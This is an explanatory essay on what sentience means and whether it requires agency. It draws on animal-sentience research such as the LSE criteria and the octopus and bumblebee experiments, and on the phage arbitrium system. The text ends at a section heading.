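# What makes a being sentient, and does sentience require the capacity to decide or to act on one's own goals?

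## What do sentience, agency and having a goal mean?

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A person with a toothache is sentient and a stone is not. Almost everyone would also call a dog with a burned paw sentient. Many other living things, such as crabs, bees, oak trees and bacteria, are harder to classify because they react to what happens to them but we can't ask them whether it hurts.

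Attempts to say which beings are sentient often bring in agency, roughly the capacity to act and pursue goals. Pain makes an animal pull away and pleasure makes it come back, so perhaps only creatures that have something to decide can feel. But many processes that look purposeful, such as digestion, go on with no apparent feeling, and we can at least imagine someone who feels a great deal but can't do anything about it. Whether sentience or agency requires the other depends heavily on what the words mean, and each has several meanings in current use.

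### Meanings of "sentience"

In its broadest sense, "sentience" means responsiveness to stimuli. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, a 2024 paper on lab-grown brain tissue, notes that some writers use it this way and therefore count plants as sentient. This usage has a nineteenth-century precursor. According to *Sentience* (2018), an essay on the word's Victorian history, a term for individual beings also came to be used in physiology, where writers attributed feeling to parts of bodies such as muscle or tissue. The modern usage differs in that it doesn't require feeling.

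Klein (2016) traces a debate among physiologists about where in the body feeling stops to 1853, when Eduard Pflüger experimented on decapitated animals. Physiologists seem to have used the common frog most often, with its brain destroyed and its spinal cord largely intact. Such a frog still wipes at acid on its skin with a foot, so they had good reason to wonder. Either the spinal cord feels the acid or wiping doesn't require feeling. Anyone who defines sentience as responsiveness can't ask which is true, because that definition already counts the frog as sentient.

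In a broader tradition, "sentience" covers every felt experience, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. An experience is felt if there is something it is like to have it, which philosophers usually call phenomenal consciousness. Looking at a grey wall counts if there is something it is like to see it. Browning and Birch (2022) call this the broad sense of the word in their survey *Animal sentience*. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) argues for the broad sense on the ground that a word about feeling should cover feelings of every sort, including sights and sounds as well as pains and pleasures.

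In what Browning and Birch call the narrow sense, sentience covers only experiences with valence, meaning those that feel pleasant or unpleasant, such as hunger, boredom, comfort and excitement. Pain has a sensory part, the sensation of injury at a particular place, and an affective part, the unpleasantness that makes it bad. The philosopher Peter Singer's 1979 definition of sentience is also narrow: "the capacity to suffer or experience enjoyment or happiness".

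From here on, "sentience" has the narrow sense, and "felt experience" refers to the broad one. This is partly because people who ask whether a lobster is sentient mostly want to know about its moral standing, that is, whether it matters morally for its own sake, and Singer ties that to the capacity for good and bad experience. Similarly, the UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006 lets national authorities extend its protection to invertebrates based on scientific evidence that they can experience "pain or suffering". The narrow sense also suits a question about goals, because a creature that feels something bad seems to have a stake in whether it stops, whereas a neutral experience, such as seeing grey, gives no one a reason to act.

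The definition also leaves open how feeling relates to deciding. Donald Broom, an animal welfare scientist, set a much stricter standard in 2014, which Browning and Birch quote. He requires a sentient being to have feelings and some awareness, and also to be able to evaluate the actions of others, remember some of its own actions and their consequences, and assess risks and benefits. Sentience then requires something close to decision-making, but only because he included these abilities in the definition.

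The opposite mistake is to treat responsiveness as feeling. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, a 2026 paper, defines sentience as the capacity for valenced responses, which it describes as meaningful experiences of preference. Its basic example is bacteria that avoid toxins and move toward nutrients. This behavior shows that bacteria respond differently to food and poison, but not that they experience a preference. Biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, may be right, but it needs an argument.

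The narrow sense has drawbacks too. It leaves out any being that might see and hear without ever finding anything pleasant or unpleasant, and it is hard to test. Researchers can separate conscious from unconscious vision in people by backward masking, in which a second image follows so quickly that the first never reaches awareness, but Browning and Birch know of no equivalent for affect. In practice, scientists look for markers, observable features that make it more likely that a being is sentient. In *The edge of sentience*, Birch (2024) calls a being a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic, evidence-based possibility that it is sentient.

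### The neurons that played Pong

A dispute over cells in a dish shows why the choice of definition matters. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew cortical neurons on electrode chips and connected them to the arcade game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to intercept a ball. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Each chip held roughly a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the system.

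Eight electrodes formed a sensory area, where the place and rate of stimulation indicated the ball's position. Activity in one motor region moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. When the paddle met the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same 100 Hz burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation and the ball set off again in a random direction.

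The design rests on the free energy principle, a theory that any self-organising system tends to act in ways that make its inputs less surprising. If that is right, unpredictable stimulation after each miss should push a culture toward patterns of activity that miss the ball less often. Over 399 sessions, the team compared cultures that received sensory input about the ball with chips that held only nutrient medium, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and simulations in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures with sensory input produced longer rallies in the last fifteen minutes of play than in the first five. The human cells started out worse than the medium-only chips and the simulations, and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cells.

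Kagan and colleagues called this sentience, in the sense of being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers signed a letter of objection. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) defended scientists' hostile reaction as legitimate and raised concerns about the central claim, that a single layer of neurons can display intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant the word to be deflationary. In their theory it is a technical term, like "surprise", which means self-information, or "belief", which means a posterior probability. They granted that papers should include glossaries and that the field needs a shared vocabulary. *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse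 intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) called for collaborators to help develop that vocabulary.

The result stands by the definition the team stated, but that definition requires very little, and the finding loses nothing without it. Tara Spires-Jones, in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), called the same results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". On the narrow definition, the experiment brings us no closer to knowing whether the cells are sentient. Four seconds of noise changed what the cells did, but rally lengths cannot show whether the noise was unpleasant to anyone. Adopting the narrow definition therefore means replacing a property that a laboratory can demonstrate within minutes of play with one that no current experiment demonstrates directly. That seems worth it, because the demonstrable property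 is not the one that would make it wrong to mistreat the dish.

### Grades of agency

Kagan and colleagues also described the cultures' activity as "goal-directed", a term about as ambiguous as "sentience". It helps to distinguish between grades of agency.

The lowest level of agency is the automatic response. In a history of the reflex, François Clarac gives the usual dictionary definition of a reflex as an automatic response to a given stimulus after a very short delay, as opposed to spontaneous or voluntary action. For example, a person's hand jerks back from a hot pan before they have thought about it. Many people would not call this agency at all.

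A system has minimal agency when it regulates its own exchanges with its surroundings in a way that helps it continue to exist. For example, someone who runs for a bus starts to breathe harder without meaning to, which keeps their blood chemistry within survivable limits. Unlike a reflex, which is a single reaction to a single trigger, this adjustment is continuous and tends toward a particular state. A thermostat doesn't have minimal agency, because its existence doesn't depend on the room temperature it regulates.

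Psychologists call an action goal-directed when it depends on both what the animal has learned about the action's outcome and how much the animal currently values that outcome. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes the animal or machine as working out an expected value for each possible action and choosing the action with the highest. The expected value of action *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × V(*o*).

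Suppose a woman walks to the office kitchen for coffee. The machine works nine times in ten and coffee is worth 10 to her, so the walk is worth 9. Then she catches a stomach bug and coffee revolts her, so its value, V, falls to zero. Under goal-directed control, the value of the walk falls with it, and she stays at her desk. Under habitual control, she has stored a value for the walk itself, learned from the mornings when it got her coffee. Her illness doesn't change that stored value, so she still walks to the machine. Dung thinks it is unclear how widespread goal-directed control is among animals.

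Deliberation is weighing options or reasons before settling on one. For example, a tenant deliberates when she lists the arguments for moving nearer to her parents and crosses one out as selfish. Dung sets a similar requirement for what he calls intentional agency. He suggests that it takes beliefs and the ability to consider one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or revise them.

A ladder like this simplifies. Dung, who wants to know which AI systems are agents, treats agency as having five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting to act without outside intervention, and learning), efficacy (affecting the world without relying on someone else to mediate), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A being may score high on one dimension and low on another, so there may be no answer to which of two beings has more agency. On his account, people with locked-in syndrome, who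 can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but keep the other four. They have lost part of their agency, but it would be badly wrong to say they have none.

"Having a goal" has a similar range of meanings. A biological goal is an end state that a living thing's parts and behaviour serve because of natural selection or self-maintenance, whether or not the thing represents it. The runner's lungs, for example, keep blood chemistry stable without representing it. In goal-directed action, the animal does represent the outcome. Dung's minimal notion, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Every living organism passes this test, while a table and a pocket calculator fail. A chess program also passes, because treating it as if it wanted the opponent's queen helps to predict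 its moves. It has no biological goal, however, because capturing queens does nothing to keep it in existence. Bacteria can therefore have goals in both the biological sense and Dennett's, whether or not they represent those goals.

### What "requires" means

One thing is necessary for another if the second never occurs without the first, and sufficient if the second always occurs when the first does. Oxygen is necessary for a candle flame but not sufficient, since a candle surrounded by oxygen still has to be lit. Browning and Birch read Singer as claiming that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for having morally significant interests, meaning that every sentient being has such interests and nothing else does.

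The claim that sentience requires agency means that nothing can be sentient without being an agent. A single creature that feels without being an agent would refute it. An agent that feels nothing would refute the converse claim, that agency requires sentience. If both kinds of creature are possible, neither capacity requires the other. Both claims could also be true, in which case nothing would have one capacity without the other.

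The strength of a claim linking sentience to agency depends on the grade of agency. Saying that sentience requires deliberation is a strong claim, and hard to believe because newborn babies seem sentient but unable to deliberate. Saying that it requires minimal agency is a much weaker claim. Conversely, it is fairly modest to claim that deliberation requires sentience, though Dung assumes that even acting on reasons does not, and admits that this assumption is controversial. The claim that minimal agency requires sentience is bold, because if every living thing has minimal agency, it implies that every living thing is sentient, a view called biopsychism.

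Finding that feeling and agency always occur together would not settle much either. Animals with hearts generally have kidneys, but having a heart does not consist in having kidneys. Feeling and agency may have evolved in the same bodies for reasons that have little bearing on whether one could exist without the other.

In *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul, Aristotle uses "soul" to mean roughly the capacities that make a thing alive. In his account, plants can only nourish themselves and reproduce, while animals also have sensation, beginning with touch. He argues that whatever has sensation also has pleasure and pain, and therefore desire, because appetite is desire for what is pleasant. Moving from place to place is a separate capacity, which some animals lack. A creature permanently fixed to a rock is still an animal if it has touch, and so it still has desires. Aristotle holds that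 only animals that can reason are able to deliberate.

So for Aristotle, a being that feels also wants, but it need not be able to move from place to place or deliberate. The weak point is his step from sensation to pleasure and pain, which rules out by argument alone any being whose experiences are all neutral. The argument also depends on his test for sensation. He observes that when some insects are cut in two, both halves go on moving and reacting, and he concludes that each half has sensation, and therefore pleasure, pain and desire. Anyone who doubts that the spinal cord of Pflüger's frog felt the acid will also doubt that each half of the insect has sensation.

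## Which features are used to tell sentient from non-sentient beings?

Aristotle's test for sensation isn't enough, because an animal can react to damage without feeling it. Biologists use "nociception" for the detection of actual or imminent damage by nerve endings that respond only to strong heat, pressure or chemicals, whereas pain is an unpleasant experience. Crump, a biologist who studies invertebrate sentience, gives the example of someone touching a hot stove. Signals from the hand reach the spinal cord and take two paths. One leads back to the arm muscles, which pull the hand away, and the other leads to the brain, where the person feels the burn slightly after the hand starts moving. The pain therefore can't have caused the movement. A crab jerking its leg away from something hot is likewise good evidence of nociception but very little evidence of pain.

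### Why no single test exists

The best evidence that another person is in pain is that they say so. Experts have made bad mistakes about beings who can't tell us. According to Crump, many surgeons into the 1980s rarely gave babies anaesthetics because they thought their screaming and writhing were reflexes.

Brain structure helps identify some sentient animals. In people, the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has the closest known links to felt experience. Other mammals also have a neocortex, and birds have a structure with similar connections, so few scientists doubt that mammals and birds are sentient. Some critics conclude that fish feel no pain because they have no neocortex, but this inference is weak, since a different kind of brain might produce feeling in another way. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and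 Decapod Crustaceans*, point out that an octopus's eye has a very different structure from a mammal's, yet nobody concludes that octopuses can't see.

Criteria for sentience can also be too inclusive. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, backs away from acid and swims off in another direction. Hardly anyone thinks it feels pain, presumably because it has no nervous system. Browning and Birch ask why lacking a nervous system should count against feeling pain when lacking a neocortex doesn't. They admit that no theory of consciousness is mature enough to answer this without controversial assumptions.

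Researchers therefore fall back on markers, which work as evidence in the way that symptoms do. A marker supports sentience if sentient beings are more likely to have it than non-sentient ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(marker given sentient) / P(marker given not sentient)

Suppose someone thinks crabs are as likely to be sentient as not, and that some behaviour is three times as likely in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one. Seeing crabs do it raises the odds that they are sentient from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 per cent. Seeing a second, independent behaviour that is equally strong evidence raises them to 9:1, or 90 per cent. But if the second behaviour always accompanies the first, seeing it as well doesn't change the odds.

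These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how often non-sentient animals show a given behaviour, because measuring that would require a group of animals already known to be non-sentient. Researchers get round this partly by studying people, who can report what they notice. An ability that people show only when they are aware of a stimulus is a better marker of sentience than one they also show without being aware of it. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, cite evidence that people can learn simple associations unconsciously. Awareness seems to matter more for trace conditioning, in which a gap in time separates a cue from what it predicts, and for reversal learning, in which two options swap values. This approach assumes that abilities that require awareness in people also require it in other animals.

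### The eight criteria of the London School of Economics review

In 2020 the UK government asked a team including Birch, at the London School of Economics (LSE), whether animal welfare law should cover cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives). Birch and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies and judged each group against eight criteria. The table gives the criteria and the team's confidence that octopuses and true crabs meet them.

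| Criterion | What the animal has or does | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Has receptors sensitive to harmful stimuli | Very high | High |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Has brain regions that can combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Connections | Has nerve pathways linking the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low |
| 4. Effects of painkillers | Responds differently to harm under the influence of its own neurotransmitters, or of drugs such as anaesthetics, in the way we would expect if they eased pain or distress | High | Very high |
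| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest a common measure of value | Medium | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Tends, guards or rubs a wound in ways that suggest it represents where the wound is | Very high | Very high |
| 7. Associative learning | Learns to link harm with a neutral stimulus, or learns new ways to avoid harm | Very high | High |
| 8. Valuing painkillers | When injured, learns to take a painkiller, learns to prefer a place that offers one, or puts it ahead of needs such as food | High | Very low |

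The list revises one that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991. Under the older list, any response "functionally similar to the human response" counted, so a reflex could qualify. Reluctance to go through a painful procedure again also counted, but that might only be sensitisation, a heightened reaction to something an animal has met before. Jellyfish and sea anemones show sensitisation without a central nervous system. Criterion 7 therefore excludes sensitisation, along with habituation, in which an animal gradually stops reacting to a repeated stimulus.

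The team grades an animal by counting the criteria it meets with high or very high confidence. On Crump and colleagues' full scale, meeting seven or eight criteria is "very strong evidence" of sentience, five or six is "strong evidence", three or four is "substantial evidence" and two is "some evidence". If an animal meets one or none, its sentience is "unknown or unlikely", depending on whether good studies have looked for the other criteria and failed to find them. Octopuses meet seven criteria, which is very strong evidence, and true crabs meet five, which is strong evidence.

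A low rating usually reflects a lack of research. The team never had high confidence that any group failed a criterion. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, an update covering evidence up to 2024, Schnell, Browning and colleagues again credit octopuses with meeting seven criteria, but cuttlefish and squid with four and nautiluses with only one. Few scientists have looked for sentience in nautiluses. Among insects, according to Crump, flies and cockroaches meet six criteria and beetles two, but there are very few relevant studies of beetles.

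The scale counts each criterion equally, although some overlap and some are stronger evidence than others. An animal that meets criterion 3 must also meet criteria 1 and 2, because a pathway between nociceptors and integrative regions requires both. Its anatomy could therefore be enough for "substantial evidence", without any observations of its behaviour. Nicola Clayton, who wrote the foreword to the LSE review, wonders whether criteria 4 and 8 go together, since both concern painkillers. If they do, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence, as in the Bayesian example. Crump and colleagues agree that the criteria are unequal. They regard criterion 8 as compelling in its own right, whereas nociceptors could only be a small part of the case. But they decided against numerical weights, which they thought would be arbitrary, and call the scale a rule of thumb.

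They also defend the list by pointing out that laboratory rats would meet every criterion, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. Yeates (2022) replies in *Ascribing Sentience* that we can't judge a test by which animals it counts as sentient when that is what's in dispute. His objection seems right, though it is weaker for rats than for sea anemones. There are plenty of other reasons to think that rats feel, while the main reason to think sea anemones don't is that they have no central nervous system.

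### An octopus in three chambers

*Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (Crook, 2021) reports the strongest single experiment on octopuses. Crook looked for evidence of the affective part of pain, its unpleasantness. She let each octopus explore three chambers and noted which it preferred. She then injected either dilute acetic acid or harmless saline under the skin of an arm and confined the animal to its preferred chamber. When the octopuses could choose again, those injected with acid avoided the chamber they had preferred, while those injected with saline did not.

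In another part of the experiment, injured octopuses received a local anaesthetic in a chamber they had not preferred, and afterwards they chose that chamber. The anaesthetic didn't have this effect on uninjured octopuses, which suggests that the injured ones valued relief. Recordings showed that the anaesthetic silenced nerve activity between the wound and the brain. The animals also treated the injury as being in a particular place. Every octopus injected with acid used its beak to strip a small area of skin from the injection site, according to Divernet's *Time to consider octopus feelings*.

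This study is therefore relevant to five criteria. The nerve recordings concern the pathway from wound to brain (criterion 3), and the anaesthetic changed the animals' response to injury (4). The animals also directed their behaviour at the wound (6), learned to avoid a place (7) and came to prefer one that offered relief (8). A withdrawal reflex can't explain the change in preference, because the chamber itself never hurt them.

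Crook goes further in Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*. She describes the octopuses as comparing the bad experience with their usual pain-free state and deciding that the usual state was better, which she says takes "a lot of conscious processing". The result can be explained without this comparison. Relief might have raised the value that the octopus stored for a place, as good coffees raised the value of a walk to the machine in the earlier example, and the octopus would then go there. Even then, injury made a place worse for the animal and relief made a place better, which is roughly what we would expect if injury feels bad. The octopus's brain might still assign these values without any feeling.

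### Bees, heat and sugar

A motivational trade-off is a choice in which an animal accepts harm for a reward, or gives up a reward to avoid harm. Browning and Birch report that hermit crabs that receive electric shocks inside their shells are less likely to leave if the shell is good. This counts as evidence of sentience because a reflex would make the crab leave at the same level of shock however good the shell was.

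Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, offered bees four feeders of sugar water, two unheated and two heated to 55 °C, which is hot enough to be harmful. The heated feeders held a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the unheated ones held between 10 and 40 per cent, depending on the group. The bees avoided the heated feeders when all four were equally sweet, but the less sugar the unheated feeders held, the more the bees fed from the heated ones.

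Colours marked the feeders, so the bees could learn to tell them apart and choose before tasting the sugar. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the trade-off took place in the brain. They also offered trained bees unheated feeders containing only water. The bees still favoured the colour that had marked hot, sweet feeders if the alternative had been much less sweet. The statistical evidence for this is limited, because the team found no significant difference between choices from memory and choices with heat and sugar present, which is weaker than showing that there is no difference.

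Read and Nityananda challenged the main result in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, using a model from signal detection theory, which describes how a system makes decisions from noisy information. They argue that a trade-off by itself shows little, because a bee would produce one by simply adding a fixed liking for sugar and a fixed aversion to heat. Flexible weighing would show up as a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of heat would depend on how good the alternative is. They found no reliable interaction in their reanalysis.

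Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* (2026), accept that standard and say that their data meet it. They had excluded nine of 41 bees that did not prefer the sweeter feeders even when no feeder was heated. In their analysis the interaction has a P value of 0.033, meaning a result at least this extreme would occur about one time in thirty if there were no interaction. The value is 0.037 with all 41 bees, and 0.041 without one unusual bee that the critics singled out. Read and Nityananda reached a different result largely because they modelled every bee as reacting to heat in the same way. The bees clearly differed, and the critics' model fits the data much worse.

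Gibbons and colleagues seem to have the stronger statistical argument. Still, all three p-values are only just below the conventional cut-off of 0.05, and an independent repeat of the experiment would be more useful than another reanalysis. The evidence that the bees felt anything is even weaker. Their response involved the brain, so it was more than a local reflex, but people's brains do a lot without their awareness. According to Browning and Birch, the animal welfare scientist Marian Dawkins complains that her colleagues find evidence of an emotional state and immediately assume that the animal feels it, although some emotional responses in people are unconscious.

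### Unlimited associative learning

Criterion 7 is problematic because it requires only quite a simple kind of learning. Even a rat's spinal cord, disconnected from the brain, can learn simple associations and make simple trade-offs, as Crump and colleagues acknowledge. As with Pflüger's frog, this may involve no feeling. Schnell and colleagues have since tightened the criterion to require "sophisticated" associative learning.

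Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka had already proposed a more demanding marker. They call it unlimited associative learning and explain it in a 2020 paper with Birch, *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*. It bundles several abilities:

- The animal can learn about a compound stimulus, for example that a blue triangle means food when neither blue things nor triangles do so on their own.
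- It can learn about stimuli and actions that are new to it, including ones that its ancestors never met.
- It can build one association on another. If a tone predicts food and a light predicts the tone, the animal comes to respond to the light.
- It can learn across a gap in time between a cue and its outcome.
- It can quickly change the value it attaches to something when circumstances change.

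The learning is "unlimited" in that an animal can keep combining stimuli and actions in new ways throughout its life, within the limits of its memory and senses.

Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that open-ended learning is evidence of feeling because an animal couldn't learn this way without having all of eight features. They think most consciousness researchers would accept that these features together are enough for a minimal kind of felt experience. The eight are the wide sharing of information across the brain, the binding of separate features into one perception, selective attention, representation of the world and the body, integration of information over time, a system for evaluating things, agency in a body, and a distinction between self and other.

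They offer the ability as a marker of when felt experience had evolved, but they don't define experience as learning. Someone whose brain injury has destroyed their ability to form new associations may still be in pain, and an animal that fails the test might likewise feel something. Passing the test is therefore much stronger evidence for feeling than failing it is against.

Ginsburg and Jablonka claim that the eight features, which include agency, are jointly sufficient for feeling. This doesn't mean each is necessary, so an animal might lack agency, have the other seven and still feel. Their proposal gives a reason to expect agency and feeling in the same animals, but it doesn't show that feeling requires agency.

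According to Browning and Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute sentience to vertebrates, cephalopods, and arthropods such as insects and crustaceans, and possibly to some annelids, the group that includes earthworms. These groups include many species that nobody has tested. The LSE criteria favour a similar set of animals, but both approaches rely heavily on learning and central brains, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

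### Choice as evidence

Three of the LSE criteria concern anatomy: nociceptors, integrative brain regions and the connections between them. Criterion 7 concerns learning. Criteria 5 and 8, on trade-offs and on valuing painkillers, concern choice, although the octopuses had to learn about the chambers before they could choose between them. The other two are harder to place, because the effect of painkillers on an animal's behaviour reveals something about its chemistry, and tending a wound is flexible action that needn't involve choosing between options.

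True crabs reach "strong evidence" in the review although the team's confidence is low on trade-offs and very low on valuing painkillers. This shows that the LSE scale doesn't treat choosing as part of being sentient. If it did, that much doubt about whether crabs choose would carry over to whether they feel. An animal could meet the six other criteria, show no sign of choice, and still count as having strong evidence of sentience. Choice counts as evidence because feeling would help to explain it. An animal that has to compare hunger with the risk of injury needs some common measure, and pleasantness and unpleasantness could provide one.

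Even where choice counts as evidence of sentience, the criteria don't require deliberation. Crump and colleagues use "flexibility" in a sense that doesn't imply planning or reflection. The animal only needs to respond to the same harm in different ways depending on its situation.

Some of the team have mixed the evidence for sentience with its definition. The 2021 review defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings. Schnell and colleagues, a group with the same five members, write that sentience implies a brain that monitors bodily states, experiences them as pleasant or unpleasant, and uses that assessment to guide action. Read strictly, this rules out a creature that suffers but can't use its suffering to guide what it does. The evidence in their paper doesn't support such a strong claim, and the eight criteria don't depend on it. The 2021 definition is better because it leaves open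 whether a sentient being must be able to act on its feelings.

### Worms and the starting assumption

In *Developing Valid Behavioral Indicators of Animal Pain* (2020), Elizabeth Irvine argues that many of the usual behavioural signs of pain may have no causal connection with it. Her example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a species of roundworm, most of which have 302 neurons. These worms will cross a barrier they normally avoid to reach an attractive smell, and hungry worms do so more readily. This looks like a motivational trade-off, but few people are confident that the worm feels anything.

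Defenders of the marker can reply that not every trade-off counts. Crump and colleagues require behaviour too sophisticated to be explained by one stimulus inhibiting the reflex to another. The bee experiment used learned colours partly to rule out that explanation. But worms can also learn associations, so by this standard bees and worms differ in degree, and nobody knows how much sophistication is enough.

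The philosopher Kristin Andrews would approach the worm differently. In *"All animals are conscious"* (2024), she proposes that consciousness science adopt its title as a starting assumption and study how animals' experiences differ. Researchers now tend to treat an animal as unconscious until it shows enough markers, which she thinks holds the science back. A good theory of consciousness would have to cover simple animals as well as complex ones, and researchers won't study experience in worms if they assume that worms have none.

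Someone who assumes that worms feel nothing can therefore take Irvine's worm as a sign that trade-offs are poor evidence of feeling, while someone who assumes that trade-offs are good evidence can conclude that worms perhaps feel something. More trade-off experiments won't show which of them is right. In the Bayesian formula, the weight of the marker depends on how often non-sentient animals show it, and we can't know that without already knowing whether worms are sentient.

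Andrews's proposal makes sense as a research strategy but is less useful for finding what separates sentient beings from others. Assuming that worms are conscious is not evidence that they are, and the proposal makes the same assumption about sponges, which have no neurons. The proposal also concerns felt experience in general, which could be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. At the other extreme, Arndt, van der Staay and Goerlich (2024), in *Near and Dear*, think sentience is probably limited to a small proportion of animals, nearly all of them vertebrates. They note that evidence for other animals is scarce or absent. That is a reason for uncertainty, and much of the scarcity comes from a lack of studies.

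Andrews has nevertheless worked with people who rely on markers. She, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo were among the organisers of the April 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Its signatories see strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including cephalopods, decapods and insects. They add that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility when making decisions that affect the animal. In *Evaluating animal consciousness* (*Science*, 2025), Andrews, Birch and Sebo defend the search for markers as a way to make progress without first agreeing on a theory.

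Birch's idea of a sentience candidate also depends on a realistic possibility of sentience. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends that policymakers ask whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking "Is it sentient?" A being is a candidate only if there is enough evidence of sentience that ignoring the possibility would be irresponsible, and enough to work out what might harm the being and what precautions would help. An investigation priority falls short of this, but further investigation is urgent. These categories help people decide what to do while they disagree about which beings feel, but they can't resolve the disagreement, because a sentience candidate may turn out to feel nothing.

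### Feelings other than pain

Seven of the eight LSE criteria concern harm, injury or painkillers, but sentience doesn't require pain, as DeGrazia points out in *On the possibility of invertebrate sentience* (2020). He once wrote that insects were very likely not sentient, partly because of a report that locusts keep eating while something eats them. He now thinks he was overconfident and somewhat prejudiced. Criteria centred on pain can miss sentience in an animal like the locust, which might be indifferent to injury and still enjoy food or feel fear.

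Browning and Birch report that bees become more "pessimistic" about ambiguous cues after being shaken and more "optimistic" after an unexpected sugar reward. Welfare scientists usually take such biases in vertebrates as signs of mood. Crump describes an experiment in which crayfish avoided the lit arms of a cross-shaped tank after exposure to an electric field, and an anti-anxiety drug reversed the effect.

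In *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* (2026), a response to Birch's book, Lane and Clayton propose using the LSE criteria only to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake. A separate profile would then describe the animal's experience along five dimensions that Birch and colleagues proposed in 2020: how rich its perception is, how rich its evaluations are, how unified its experience is at one time, how far it extends over time, and whether it includes a sense of self. This would improve the care of captive octopuses and crabs. It wouldn't help an animal that has feelings but no pain, because such an animal might never meet the LSE criteria. Schnell and colleagues respond to the general complaint that the list concentrates on pain by saying that most existing studies do too. That is a fair defence of a list for reviewing evidence, but it means that a poor score can reflect the researchers'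 interests as much as the animal's mind.

Birch and colleagues also deliberately chose criteria based on abilities that require centralised processing, because they thought scientists would not widely accept a criterion that an animal without a central nervous system could meet. This works well for comparing crabs with octopuses. But a bacterium or an oak fails the criteria on brain regions whatever it does, so we learn little from its low score that we hadn't already assumed.

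## Do viruses and bacteria make decisions or want anything?

Biologists often write that viruses and bacteria make decisions, although neither has a nervous system. If this is literally true, deciding doesn't require a brain, and perhaps feeling doesn't either. One of the best-understood examples is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, which can either kill its host or lie dormant inside it.

A phage needs a bacterium's machinery to read its genes, copy them and build new virus particles. This usually continues until the cell bursts and releases the particles. Some phages can instead insert their DNA into the bacterium's DNA and go dormant. The cell then lives on, copies the viral DNA whenever it divides, and is immune to further infection by the same phage. Damage to the cell's DNA can later reactivate the virus.

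### The arbitrium system

Erez, Steinberger-Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Communication between viruses guides lysis-lysogeny decisions*, tested whether infected bacteria release a chemical that warns other bacteria. They infected cultures of *Bacillus subtilis*, each with one of four phages, waited three hours, and filtered out the bacteria and viruses. They then infected fresh bacteria in the remaining liquid with the same phage. They found no such signal, but one phage, phi3T, killed far fewer bacteria in liquid left over from its own earlier infections.

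An enzyme that breaks down proteins removed the effect. The active ingredient was a peptide, a chain of six amino acids, which infected cells make from a viral gene. The team named it arbitrium, Latin for "decision". An hour after infection, 48 per cent of bacteria given synthetic peptide carried the dormant virus, compared with 18 per cent of those without it.

The system uses three viral genes, *aimP*, *aimR* and *aimX*. Soon after the phage's DNA enters a bacterium, the cell starts making the proteins AimP and AimR. It exports AimP, and bacterial enzymes outside the cell trim it to the six-amino-acid peptide. Other bacteria then take in the peptide through a channel they use to import peptides generally.

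Early in an outbreak there is very little peptide. In a newly infected cell, AimR proteins pair up and attach to the viral DNA near *aimX*. The cell then expresses *aimX* (makes the gene's product), which favours bursting. After several rounds of infection the peptide has built up, so bacteria already contain it when the virus arrives. The peptide binds to AimR, the pairs separate and detach from the DNA, and *aimX* expression falls more than twentyfold. The virus is then more likely to go dormant.

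*Antagonistic interactions between phage and host factors control arbitrium lysis–lysogeny decision* (Zamora-Caballero, Chmielowska and colleagues, 2024) revised Erez and colleagues' account, in which AimR switched *aimX* on and *aimX* favoured bursting in some unknown way. The cell reads *aimP* and *aimX* as one continuous stretch, and AimR prevents it from stopping before it reaches *aimX*. In phi3T, *aimX* codes for a small protein that blocks MazF, a toxin made by the bacterium. Active MazF favours dormancy, and the virus went dormant much less often in bacteria without it. The outcome therefore depends on the host's proteins as well as the virus's.

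Natural selection would favour such a system because a lot of peptide means many recent infections, so there are probably few uninfected bacteria left for new particles to enter. A virus then has better prospects staying inside a living cell than bursting it.

### What "decision" means here

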